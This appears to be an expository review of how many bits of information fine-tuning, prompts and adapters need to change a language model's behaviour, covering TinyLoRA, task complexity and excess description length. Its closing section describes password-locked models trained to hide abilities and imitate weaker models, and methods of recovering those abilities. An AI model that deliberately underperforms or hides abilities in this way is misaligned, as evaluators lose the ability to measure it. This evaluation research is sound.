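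The higher baseline also has a problem. Morris and colleagues took the table's scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from a 2025 paper by Zeng and colleagues. That paper's title refers to open base models, whereas TinyLoRA started from the instruction-tuned version. If the borrowed scores are for the base model, the table compares two different models. The instruction-tuned one may have started with higher scores, in which case training the 13 numbers raised them less than the table implies, on the harder tests as well as on GSM8K.

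Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, in particular by making its answers longer. A model that writes out more steps often solves more problems, so gains such as the rise from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC 2023 could come from longer answers, better formatting or both.

A fairer baseline would separate these effects. The untrained model could get a prompt that spells out the expected format, with the same length limit as the trained model, and the grader could accept the right number wherever it appears. Donoway and colleagues recommend something similar for measuring information in bits, which is to score only the answer or convert all outputs to a standard form first. Any remaining gain would be due to better reasoning. If no gain remained, the experiment would still show that 208 bits can usefully change a model's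 behaviour, but not that they can make it better at mathematics.

### One new word

Another way to keep an update small is to add to the model's vocabulary and leave its existing parameters unchanged. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In neologism learning, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer adds a new token and trains only that token's embedding. The trained embedding can then stand for something that no existing word quite expresses.

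*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) tested this on Mistral 7B Instruct, where an embedding has 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained one new word to mean an answer of under 50 words, and another to mean an answer suitable for schoolchildren. For each word, they added a request using it to the 1,030 prompts of the LIMA dataset. Another model wrote a good answer to each prompt and a deliberately bad one, such as a 400-word answer when the request was for a short one. Training made the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones.

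The untrained model's answers averaged 303 words, while those in the training data averaged 41. Adding the first new word to the prompt reduced the model's average to 53, which closed 95.5% of the distance to the training data. The second new word closed 69.2% of the distance, based on a model's ratings of how child-friendly the answers were. This percentage is similar to gap recovered, but its upper reference point is the training data instead of a fully fine-tuned model.

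Ordinary instructions did about as well or better. When Park and colleagues gave the model the same instructions they had used to generate the training data, it closed 94.8% of the distance for short answers and 85.7% for child-friendly ones. The 4,096 numbers in a new word take 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, while a 100-character instruction takes 800 bits as plain text. So 4,096 numbers is far more than the task needs for behaviours this easy to describe.

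The new words also beat rank-8 LoRA adapters with 3.4 million trained parameters, but that comparison is weak. Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods, without tuning them for LoRA. Some replies from the LoRA model trained to answer briefly repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which raised its average length to 346 words, compared with a median of 75.5.

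Besides being small, a new word has the advantage of changing the model's behaviour only when someone uses it. The model can also combine it with words it already knows. When asked for answers that were "not" child-friendly in the new word's sense, the model gave more technical ones. Combining the two new words worked less well. The answers were still fairly short, averaging 82 words, but they closed only 23.4% of the distance on child-friendliness.

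### What a parameter count leaves out

If parameters had unlimited precision, their number would not limit how much information they could hold. A single number with 48 million binary digits could store an entire rank-1 adapter, as long as the fixed part of the system could unpack it. Measuring information therefore requires counting the bits per parameter as well as the parameters. Li and colleagues point out that using a random subspace reduces the number of parameters but not the bits per parameter. In TinyLoRA experiments with updates under a kilobyte, 32-bit numbers gave better accuracy than 16-bit ones even for the same total number of bytes. Thirteen parameters would take 416 bits at 32-bit precision, compared with 208 at 16-bit.

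The fixed projection also has to be described. Anyone who has the original model can recompute U, Σ and V from its weights, and can regenerate the random matrices from the seed used to start the random-number generator. A 32-bit seed is negligible next to a 6-megabyte adapter, but it would add 15% to a 208-bit update. The code that unpacks the update is longer than the update itself. Since the code is the same for every task, it has little effect on comparisons between tasks, but it greatly increases the absolute figure.

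A seed can also carry information about the task. If a researcher tries 1,024 seeds and keeps the one that works best, that choice can add as many as 10 bits, which a parameter count doesn't include. Choosing which parameters to train can add information too. A random selection can be recorded as a seed, but recording the positions of the best 100 out of 8 billion parameters would take nearly 30 bits each, more than the 16 bits for each parameter's value.

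A small update can also take a lot of computation to find. Each TinyLoRA run on GSM8K needed about 90,000 scored answers, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. The full model of 7.6 billion parameters generated every answer, even when training adjusted only 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates at every update size, with three random seeds for each, and reported the best.

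## How short a program can adapt a model to a task?

Training examples, adapters and prompts can all change what a model does, but a number of examples cannot be compared directly with a number of parameters or words. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat each as part of a computer program and measure the program's length in bits. They found that programs of about 500 bytes can greatly improve a base model's scores in school mathematics and translation, although most of those bytes are probably ordinary code.

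### The dispute over superficial alignment

Their measure grew out of a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed with LIMA the hypothesis that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly sets the format of its answers. They reasoned that, if this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

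Raghavendra and colleagues read this hypothesis as three claims: a model gets all its knowledge in pretraining, post-training is mostly about style and adds no capabilities, and a few examples are enough to reach the best score on a task. They called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, because their models kept improving with more examples.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) asked instead which part of the model has to change. They counted knowledge as superficial if a model can acquire it by changing only its last weight matrix, which produces a score for each possible next token. They added a correction to that matrix in two Llama-2 base models and trained only the correction, so that the models would imitate Meta's chat versions.

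The corrected models were as safe as the chat versions on a set of harmful questions. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, they recovered on average only 58% of the chat versions' improvement. In one problem, a corrected model got the three amounts right, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues concluded that much of alignment is superficial but that reasoning also needs deeper changes.

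### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T as a range of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

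C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to contain everything it needs to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. With a language model's weights θ as an extra input, a few lines of code might be enough. The complexity of the task given the model is therefore:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

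The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

How well a model compresses data depends heavily on whether its own size counts. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Llama-2-7B compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but the compressed file and the model together take up 14 times as much space as the original. Task complexity given a model is like the first figure, because it excludes the size of the weights.

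In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length. They set no cutoff for a low C(T_δ | θ) or a high score, because they see no principled way to choose one.

### Three ways to write the program

No one can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, so the researchers wrote many programs and measured the length and score of each. Each program's length is an upper limit on the complexity of the task at the score that program reaches.

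| What the program stores | What it does before answering | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt with a few worked examples | Puts the prompt in front of each question | Shortest programs |
| Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them | Medium lengths |
| The weights of a trained adapter | Adds the adapter to the model | Longest programs |

Prompts and training examples take up little space because the model helps to compress them with arithmetic coding, which turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* illustrates the method with the string "AIXI". The example model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so A gets the range from 0 to 0.45. Each possible second letter gets a share of that range in proportion to its probability after A. The letter I has a probability of 0.6, and its share runs from 0.09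 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the range further, and the encoder writes just enough binary digits to identify a number inside it. This example needs seven digits, compared with 32 bits for four letters of plain text.

A program decodes the number one letter at a time, by running the same model to work out the same ranges and checking which range contains the number. The width of the final range is the product of the letters' probabilities. A predictable text leaves a wide range, so a few digits are enough to specify a number within it.

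Training examples can be compressed further if the program trains the model as it decodes them. The program decodes the first batch with the original model, trains the model on it, and decodes the next batch with the updated model. As the model gets better at predicting the data, each batch takes fewer bits. The largest dataset in the experiments, an extended version of the GSM8K training set with 395,000 examples, compresses to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example. This suggests that many of the examples closely resemble one another.

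### Length against performance

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models after the first stage of pretraining: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). Besides GSM8K, they used English-to-French translation and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows rules that a script can check, such as "do not use commas". They scored translations by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

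| Model | Task | Program length | In bytes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 50 billion bits | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits | 499 bytes | 34.43 BLEU |

Without any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU in translation. On IFEval, all three reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. (Elsewhere the paper puts the figure for Olmo3-7B at 25 million bits.)

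The two shortest programs in the table contain very little information about their tasks. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits without a prompt. If the 4,358-bit GSM8K program is a prompt program, as most of the best short programs were, its compressed prompt takes up 654 bits, or 82 bytes. The translation prompt would take up 36 bytes. The script that runs the unadapted model takes 2,952 bits, so Olmo3-32B gained more than 42 points on GSM8K with 1,406 extra bits. As with the 13-parameter updates, part of that gain probably comes from answer format, since an empty prompt doesn't show a base model how to set out a solution.

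After that, longer programs add little. For Olmo3-32B, a program 275 times as long added only 6.2 points, and the longest programs did little better.

These upper limits can be very loose, as the figure for SmolLM3 shows. At 16 bits each, 3 billion parameters take 48 billion bits, so the 50-billion-bit program must be essentially a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But that copy was made by training on the 395,000 examples, which compress to about 4 megabytes. If the training is exactly repeatable, a program that stored the examples and repeated it should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. None of the data programs in the experiments matched the full copy's score. This may be partly because Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried different learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for the data programs and 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for the full copy.

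### Replies to the critics

Their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues rests on the target score δ. They argue that the hypothesis only requires a short program to reach a good score, and does not rule out that some tasks may need a great deal of information to reach a very high one. For example, Olmo3-32B reaches 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of one photograph, even if the last 20 points would take a far larger one.

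This reply is consistent with what Raghavendra and colleagues found, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Without a fixed limit on program length or a fixed target, almost any curve that rises early would count as support. The curve is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether adaptation is superficial.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that there is no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what the last matrix can express. Training only that matrix is also a poor way to find a short program. In Llama-2-7B, the matrix has about 131 million parameters, which take 262 megabytes at 16 bits each. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the last matrix of Olmo3-7B, the programs were long and scored poorly.

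The objection is fair if the question is how much information a fine-tune needs. Chen and colleagues asked where the change has to happen, which is a separate question because a change deep inside a model can still take very few bits to describe. They found that changing the last matrix was enough for safe answers but not for the full gain in mathematics, and that result still holds.

### One bit per parameter

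A fine-tune can also look small because its weights compress well. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, took models that others had already fine-tuned in full and compressed the difference from the base model. For each weight matrix, they kept only the sign of each change and a single number α for the typical size of the changes:

W_fine ≈ W_base + α × sign(W_fine − W_base)

The method sets α to the average size of the changes, then adjusts it in a short training run so that the compressed model's outputs match the original's. For Llama-2-7B Chat, this reduced a 13.48-gigabyte model to a 1.24-gigabyte update. The model's GSM8K score fell from 22.7% to 20.2%. The base model scores 13.6%, so the update kept 73% of the gain from fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, it kept 94% of the gain.

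One bit per parameter is still a lot of information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare it with their mathematics data, using SmolLM3, their smallest model:

one-bit update: 3 billion parameters × 1 bit = 3 billion bits = 375 megabytes

compressed training data: 30 million bits = 3.75 megabytes

The one-bit update is 100 times as long as the data. Since the data and a short training script are enough to recreate the fine-tuned model, at least 99% of the update's bits must be redundant.

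For a developer's full post-training, the training data can take more bits than the one-bit update. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion different tokens. At 1 bit per token, the typical figure that Thinking Machines give, these would come to 37.5 billion bits, more than 12 times the size of the one-bit update. Liu and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to run many fine-tuned models from one shared base model. For that purpose, a large file that loads quickly is better than a small one that requires repeating the training first.

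### What the length leaves out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so library code does not add to a program's length. They point out that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole adaptation in a library and calling it with one line. The most specialised library they used does arithmetic coding with language models.

They also prove that switching to another machine changes the complexity of any task by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every task. This hardly matters for a program of several megabytes, but the fixed number could be larger than a program of 4,358 bits, so small differences between the shortest programs mean little.

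A program's length also does not measure the work of finding it. An adapter program does not include the data used to train the adapter, and none of the programs include the failed attempts. Length does not measure running time either, though a data program has to fine-tune a model before it can answer any questions.

These omissions matter for measuring how much easier a set of open weights would make a dangerous task, a use that Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest. To calculate this quantity, I(T_δ ; θ), someone would need to know the length of the shortest program without the model, which they have no good way to estimate. An attacker would also care less about the program's length than about the effort of finding it.

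Nobody knows how close the measured lengths are to the true minimum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining two methods. They stored a few training examples and numbers that set how strongly each batch of examples changed each layer of the model. In extensive experiments, the combination did no better than the separate methods. This could mean that the measured lengths are already close to the minimum, or only that this combination doesn't help.

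A short program also doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. A program could list these events in a prompt. If each event compressed to perhaps 50 bits, the list would take 5,000 bits, not much more than the program that raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Judged by its length, the program would seem to elicit knowledge the model already had, even though it would be supplying new facts.

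### Short updates as evidence against memorisation

If an update is too short to store the training data, a high training score must come from something that also works on new problems. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to give the first meaningful guarantees of performance on new data for language models in pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended it to RL fine-tuning.

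The argument starts with a way of encoding updates, fixed before anyone looks at the training problems. There are at most 2^C updates that take C bits. Any one of them might do better on the training problems than on new ones by luck, but with hundreds of thousands of problems, a large difference is extremely unlikely. If C is small enough compared with the number of problems, it remains unlikely that even one of the 2^C updates is so lucky. It then doesn't matter which of them the training picked. With probability at least 1 − ε,

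true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/ε)) / 2m ]

where m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers the model generates for each.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the update is found, so Zhu and colleagues could use a large adapter in the search. They first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter with RL on Qwen3.5-4B. They then trained a much smaller TinyLoRA update, with 3,984 numbers, to imitate the larger adapter's token probabilities. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result. The compressed updates for four subjects were 3,426 to 7,987 bits long (about 430 to 1,000 bytes) and kept 84–97% of the large adapters' accuracy.

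For mathematics, C is 7,726 bits, m is 456,285 and n is 64. With ε at 5%, the formula gives a margin of 8.6 percentage points. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems adds another 2.2 points. An ordinary rank-1 adapter of 48 million bits would give a margin of several hundred points, which is too wide to guarantee any level of accuracy.

The mathematics update has one bit for every 59 training problems, so it could not have stored even a yes-or-no answer to each. Across the four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the fine-tuned model's.

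The same reasoning applies to prompts. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) encodes prompts using a language model's probabilities, so a prompt to which the model assigns high probability has a short code. If such a prompt also does well on the training examples, there is a tight upper bound on its error on new examples.

The guarantee for RL covers only the score on new problems from the same source as the training set, whatever the reason for the improvement. The 51-point gain was in writing database queries, where the base model started at about 5% and answers had to follow a strict format. A model that learned only the format would also score higher on new questions, without getting better at writing queries.

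Arguments of this type also require that the procedure for turning a short description into a model not depend on the data used to establish the guarantee (*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, 2026). In these experiments, that procedure includes the base model, Qwen3.5-4B. The mathematics problems come from NuminaMath, which has been public since 2024, and Qwen3.5 came out in 2026. If its developers trained it on some of those problems, it may have memorised their answers. A short update could then raise the training score by drawing out those answers, and the guarantee would no longer hold for new problems.

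## How many bits does a model absorb from its training data?

The school mathematics data that Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed came to about 30 million bits. A model that trains on such data keeps only part of that in a form that helps with new problems, and excess description length (EDL) estimates how much. Calculating EDL requires only the losses in an ordinary training log and a test on new examples. Experiments with EDL suggest that a model needs far less information to show an ability it already has than to learn a new one, sometimes only a few bits. EDL depends on how the training works, so it is more useful for comparisons than as an absolute amount.

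### Sending the answers to someone with the same model

EDL builds on prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"). In the usual explanation, Alice has fine-tuned a model and Bob wants an identical copy. Sending him all the weights could take billions of bits. But Bob already has the original model, the training questions and the exact training settings, including the random seed. He lacks only the answers (labels).

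Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed their training examples in much the same way. Alice encodes the first label with the original model, Bob decodes it with his copy, and both train on that example identically before she encodes the next. Once Bob has all the labels, he also has the trained model. The number of bits Alice sends is the total code length:

total code length = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_n

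Here ℓ_i is −log2 of the probability that the model gives to label i after training on the examples before it. The model predicts each label before training on it, so memorising earlier labels reduces this sum only if it helps predict later ones. A training log contains the same losses for the first pass through the data. When training uses batches, as it usually does, Alice encodes a whole batch before each update. Further passes add no bits, because Bob already has all the labels and can repeat the training alone.

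In another version, Alice and Bob retrain from scratch after every new label, so that each prediction makes full use of the earlier data. An exact calculation of this kind needs a new training run for every example, so *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) updates the model only after blocks of examples. Donoway and colleagues instead take the losses from one continuous run. This takes much less compute, but the model learns only a little from each example before predicting the next, which makes the total message longer.

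### Subtracting what the model still can't predict

The total code length keeps growing as Alice sends more answers, because it includes bits that no amount of training would eliminate, such as those that encode a writer's choice of phrasing.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, dealt with this by subtracting the lowest possible loss from every term. They called the result surplus description length (SDL):

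SDL = sum over an endless stream of examples of (model's expected loss − lowest possible loss)

They wanted a measure that would not depend on how much data a researcher had. The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, so they also let the researcher choose a loss that counts as good enough and add up only the excess above it.

Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the loss that the finished model actually reaches on new examples:

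EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_n) − n × L_test

L_test is the trained model's average loss, in bits per label, on a separate test set. Suppose a model trains on five examples, with first-pass losses of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and has a final test loss of 0.5 bits. Alice sends 8 bits in total, the sum of the first-pass losses. The trained model would still need 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 bits for five new labels of the same kind, so the EDL is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 bits.

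If the lowest possible loss were 0.3 bits per label, the surplus over the same five labels would be 8 − (5 × 0.3) = 6.5 bits. EDL is smaller because this model has not learned everything it could.

EDL also differs from the size of the improvement. In the example, the loss per label fell by 3.5 bits, from 4 to 0.5. A faster learner that reached 0.5 after one training example would have improved just as much, but its first-pass losses would total 6 bits and its EDL would be only 3.5 bits.

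EDL separates learning from memorising because it uses new examples. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the finished model's loss on the training labels, and call the remainder the prequential regret. The regret includes everything that helps the model predict the training labels, whether or not it helps on new examples. For a model that has memorised 10,000 coin flips, the regret is 10,000 bits, although the EDL is zero. For image classifiers, they found a correlation above 0.9 between the regret and the gap between training and test performance. A high regret may therefore be a sign of overfitting, which EDL tries to leave out.

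### What one label can settle

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL through a series of toy models. The simplest has random labels, like the coin flips, and also provides a check on real experiments. Shuffling a dataset's labels so that they no longer match the questions should make the EDL drop sharply, and they report that it does.

In another toy model, a learner has to choose between rules. A language model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already do all three, and one training example shows which the developer wants. If the three were equally likely, choosing one takes log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the choice applies to every later question. Donoway and colleagues think this is why very small fine-tunes can have large effects.

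They also argue that a label with few bits can remove many more bits of uncertainty about the rule, but their proposition doesn't support this. It has m equally likely rules and k possible labels, and they conclude that one example adds log2 k bits to the EDL but removes log2 m bits of uncertainty. They assume that only one rule fits the observed label and that the rules divide evenly among the labels. Both can be true only if there is exactly one rule for each label, in which case m equals k and the two amounts are the same.

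When there are more candidate rules than possible labels, one example isn't guaranteed to identify the right rule. If 1,024 rules divide evenly between "yes" and "no", the first label leaves 512, and finding the right one takes at least ten labels. In the earlier case, a single "yes" could identify the rule, but that answer was so improbable that the example supplied only about 0.01 bits on average.

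A few bits can still change a model's behaviour a lot. Suppose a model can answer any yes-or-no question correctly, but its training has not established whether the developer wants true answers or reversed ones, so it gives each answer a probability of one half. One label carries one bit, which is enough to show which kind the developer wants and raise the model's accuracy from 50% to 100% on all such questions. Most training examples for language models are also much longer than a yes or no, so one example can carry many bits.

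### Rare cases, many-part skills and answer formats

If a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions, the average saving is π × Δ, which is small when the rule rarely applies. Saving 5 bits on 1% of questions averages 0.05 bits per question, which is easy to overlook even if that 1% contains the questions that matter, such as how to make a weapon. The total number of bits is less affected. A dataset of 10,000 examples would contain about 100 of the rare ones, and if those are enough to learn the rule, the model absorbs as much about it as it would from those 100 alone. Anyone interested in a rare ability should therefore calculate EDL separately for the examples that need it.

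Other skills have many parts. Donoway and colleagues imagine a task with K equally common concepts, where one example is enough to learn each concept and knowing it saves Δ bits. After n examples the expected EDL is approximately

EDL = K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts worth 5 bits each, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Concepts seen | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
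|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 39 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 63 | 132 | 1.32 |
| 179 | 83 | 267 | 1.49 |
| 500 | 99 | 480 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 0.50 |

EDL in the first row is just over 2 bits, even though ten concepts at 5 bits each would total about 50 bits. Encoding the first ten labels takes about 48 bits more than it would with complete knowledge. But the model still doesn't know 90 of the concepts, so encoding ten new labels would also take about 45 bits more than with complete knowledge. EDL is the difference between these two excesses. While the model knows few concepts, doubling the data roughly quadruples the EDL.

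Under Donoway and colleagues' formula, EDL per example changes smoothly with the number of examples. It peaks at 1.79K examples (179 here), when the model has yet to see 17% of the concepts. They describe the change as a phase transition around the point where the model has seen every concept, which takes about K ln K examples (460 here). The change is smooth because the calculation lets the model use each concept as soon as it has seen it. A skill that is useless until every part is in place would have a sharper threshold.

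The answer format can account for most of the EDL early in training. Suppose not knowing the format initially adds 8 bits to the loss on each answer, and not knowing the skill adds 4 bits. The format's share falls steadily to zero over 20 examples, and the skill's over 2,000. After 100 examples, the EDL is about 90 bits, 80 of them from the format. After 2,000 examples it is about 4,080 bits, of which the format still contributes only 80. An experiment that stopped at 100 examples would mostly have measured how the model learned the format. Besides scoring only the answer, researchers can avoid this by teaching the format beforehand, for example with a few worked examples in the prompt.

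### What the experiments found

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, in several model families and sizes. Its main result is that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out much of the best performance a model could reach.

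Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. In elicitation, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew, but in teaching it rose at first, as in the table above. The early teaching examples were of little use until the model had learned more of the parts.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a related task. The earlier training made the second task look like elicitation and reduced the information the model needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The result is not circular, because the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves.

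The shape of the curve is weaker evidence when nobody knows what the model could do before training. In the hypothetical assistant that already knew French, excess loss fell evenly from 10 bits to zero over 20 examples. With one pass through each dataset, its EDL per example would be 2.75 bits for 10 examples, 5.25 for 20 and 2.6 for 40. The figure rises before it falls, as in teaching, even though the model already had the ability. It rises because ordinary training changes the model in small steps. Training on each small dataset for several passes should reduce this effect, since L_test comes from the finished model.

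According to Donoway and colleagues, a LoRA adapter starts to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, or somewhat more than 1 bit per trained parameter in teaching. A task with an EDL of 30,000 bits would need an adapter with 300,000 to 3 million parameters if it is elicitation, but fewer than 30,000 if it is teaching.

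It is also strange that elicitation needs more parameters per bit. If the threshold only reflected how much a parameter can store, it wouldn't depend on whether the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open. Perhaps an adapter needs a minimum number of parameters to reach an existing ability, even if selecting that ability takes few bits. That would fit the finding in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that recovering nearly the full gain took thousands of randomly chosen parameters.

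### Where the measure can mislead

The training method can change EDL without changing the final model. Donoway and colleagues compare two runs that are identical except that one has a learning rate ten times lower. Both can end with the same model, but the slower run has higher losses during training and so a higher EDL. If the French-speaking assistant took 200 examples to pick up the habit instead of 20, its EDL would rise from about 100 bits to about 1,000. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because some methods extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the method fixed in comparisons. That is harder when the models differ in size, since the best learning rate often differs too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses a very similar measure, scales its models in a way that keeps the best learning rate the same.

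EDL also depends on the size of the dataset, a dependence Whitney and colleagues had tried to avoid. In their example, a learner gets either a problem with a hint that is usually right, or only the raw data, from which it can work out the exact rule after enough examples. The hint looks better with little data and worse with a lot, so a measure tied to one dataset size can rank the two wrongly. Relatedly, a low EDL can mean either that the task was easy for the model or that the model failed to learn it. In the task with 100 concepts, ten examples give an EDL of 2 bits, the same as for a model that needed only 2 bits to show a skill it already had. Telling these cases apart requires the model's test score.

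Small errors in the test loss matter because the formula multiplies them by n. Suppose the French answers average 200 bits, with a standard deviation of 50 bits. A test set of 1,000 answers would give the average with a standard error of about 1.6 bits. With 10,000 training examples, this becomes about 16,000 bits, far more than the 100 bits the experiment is meant to detect. Smaller training sets, larger test sets and scoring only the opening words would all reduce this error. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty along with the result, especially for small datasets.

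EDL can be negative, although a model can't absorb a negative amount of information. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is at least zero if, on average, no training step makes the model worse on new examples. Training for too long or with too high a learning rate can break this condition. Suppose a model memorises 10,000 coin flips and becomes so overconfident that it gives one side a probability of 99% on every new flip. Encoding each new flip would then take about 3.3 bits on average instead of 1, and the EDL would be about −23,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues report that well-tuned training does not produce negative values on average, but developers often pass over small fine-tuning datasets many times, so the test loss is worth watching.

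EDL is also not a strict limit on how much the model absorbs. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains for its own version of the measure, both parts of the subtraction are lengths of particular codes, and shorter codes may exist for either. In the example with five labels, a code that described the labels and the model together in 6 bits instead of 8 would reduce the model's share from 5.5 bits to 3.5. If the total stayed at 8 bits but a better code needed only 1 bit for the labels given the model, the model's share would rise to 7 bits.

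The same paper uses another method, requential coding, that does give an explicit code for the trained model. Alice sends text that a teacher model might have written instead of the real training text, and the number of bits she needs depends only on the difference between the teacher's predictions and those of the model in training. On the paper's datasets, the simpler estimate was typically several times larger than this code, although both methods ranked the datasets in mostly the same order by how much they contained to learn. The experiments trained models from scratch, so the ratio may differ for fine-tuning. Requential coding typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler estimate.

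Task complexity is the least information that could produce a change in behaviour, and a model may absorb more than that in training. If an experiment finds an EDL of 1,000 bits, someone might still be able to get the same behaviour with 50, even if the EDL figure is exact. Donoway and colleagues also define EDL only for supervised fine-tuning. In RL, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, so Alice has no fixed list of labels to send.

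## Does a behaviour the model already has take less to bring out?

Researchers can test whether existing behaviours need less training by hiding an ability or habit in a model and measuring how much training it takes to bring it out. In such tests, one correct example is often enough to recover a hidden ability. Habits a model already shows in rare circumstances also take less training to bring out than habits it has never shown. The tests are better at ranking behaviours than at measuring how much information each one needs.

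### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to write programs as bad as those of a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

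For tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, SFT on a single good demonstration repeated many times often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on academic subjects, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative and easier to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits on average, while a page of code can carry hundreds.

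When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, adding more of them did not raise performance to the level that the password unlocked. The subject of the demonstrations mattered less, because demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. However, demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little.

RL could also recover hidden abilities without any demonstrations, provided the locked model sometimes got an answer right. It worked well for code but less well for mathematics, where the weak model was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

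Locking a model after training may change its behaviour only superficially and leave the underlying ability intact, which would make the ability unusually easy to recover. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained toy models with 18 million parameters to apply chains of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

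### When a prompt works better than training

Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of revealing hidden abilities. They built password-locked models and a more resistant kind made by circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the abilities of both kinds, but activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal values while it runs, did not. In code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

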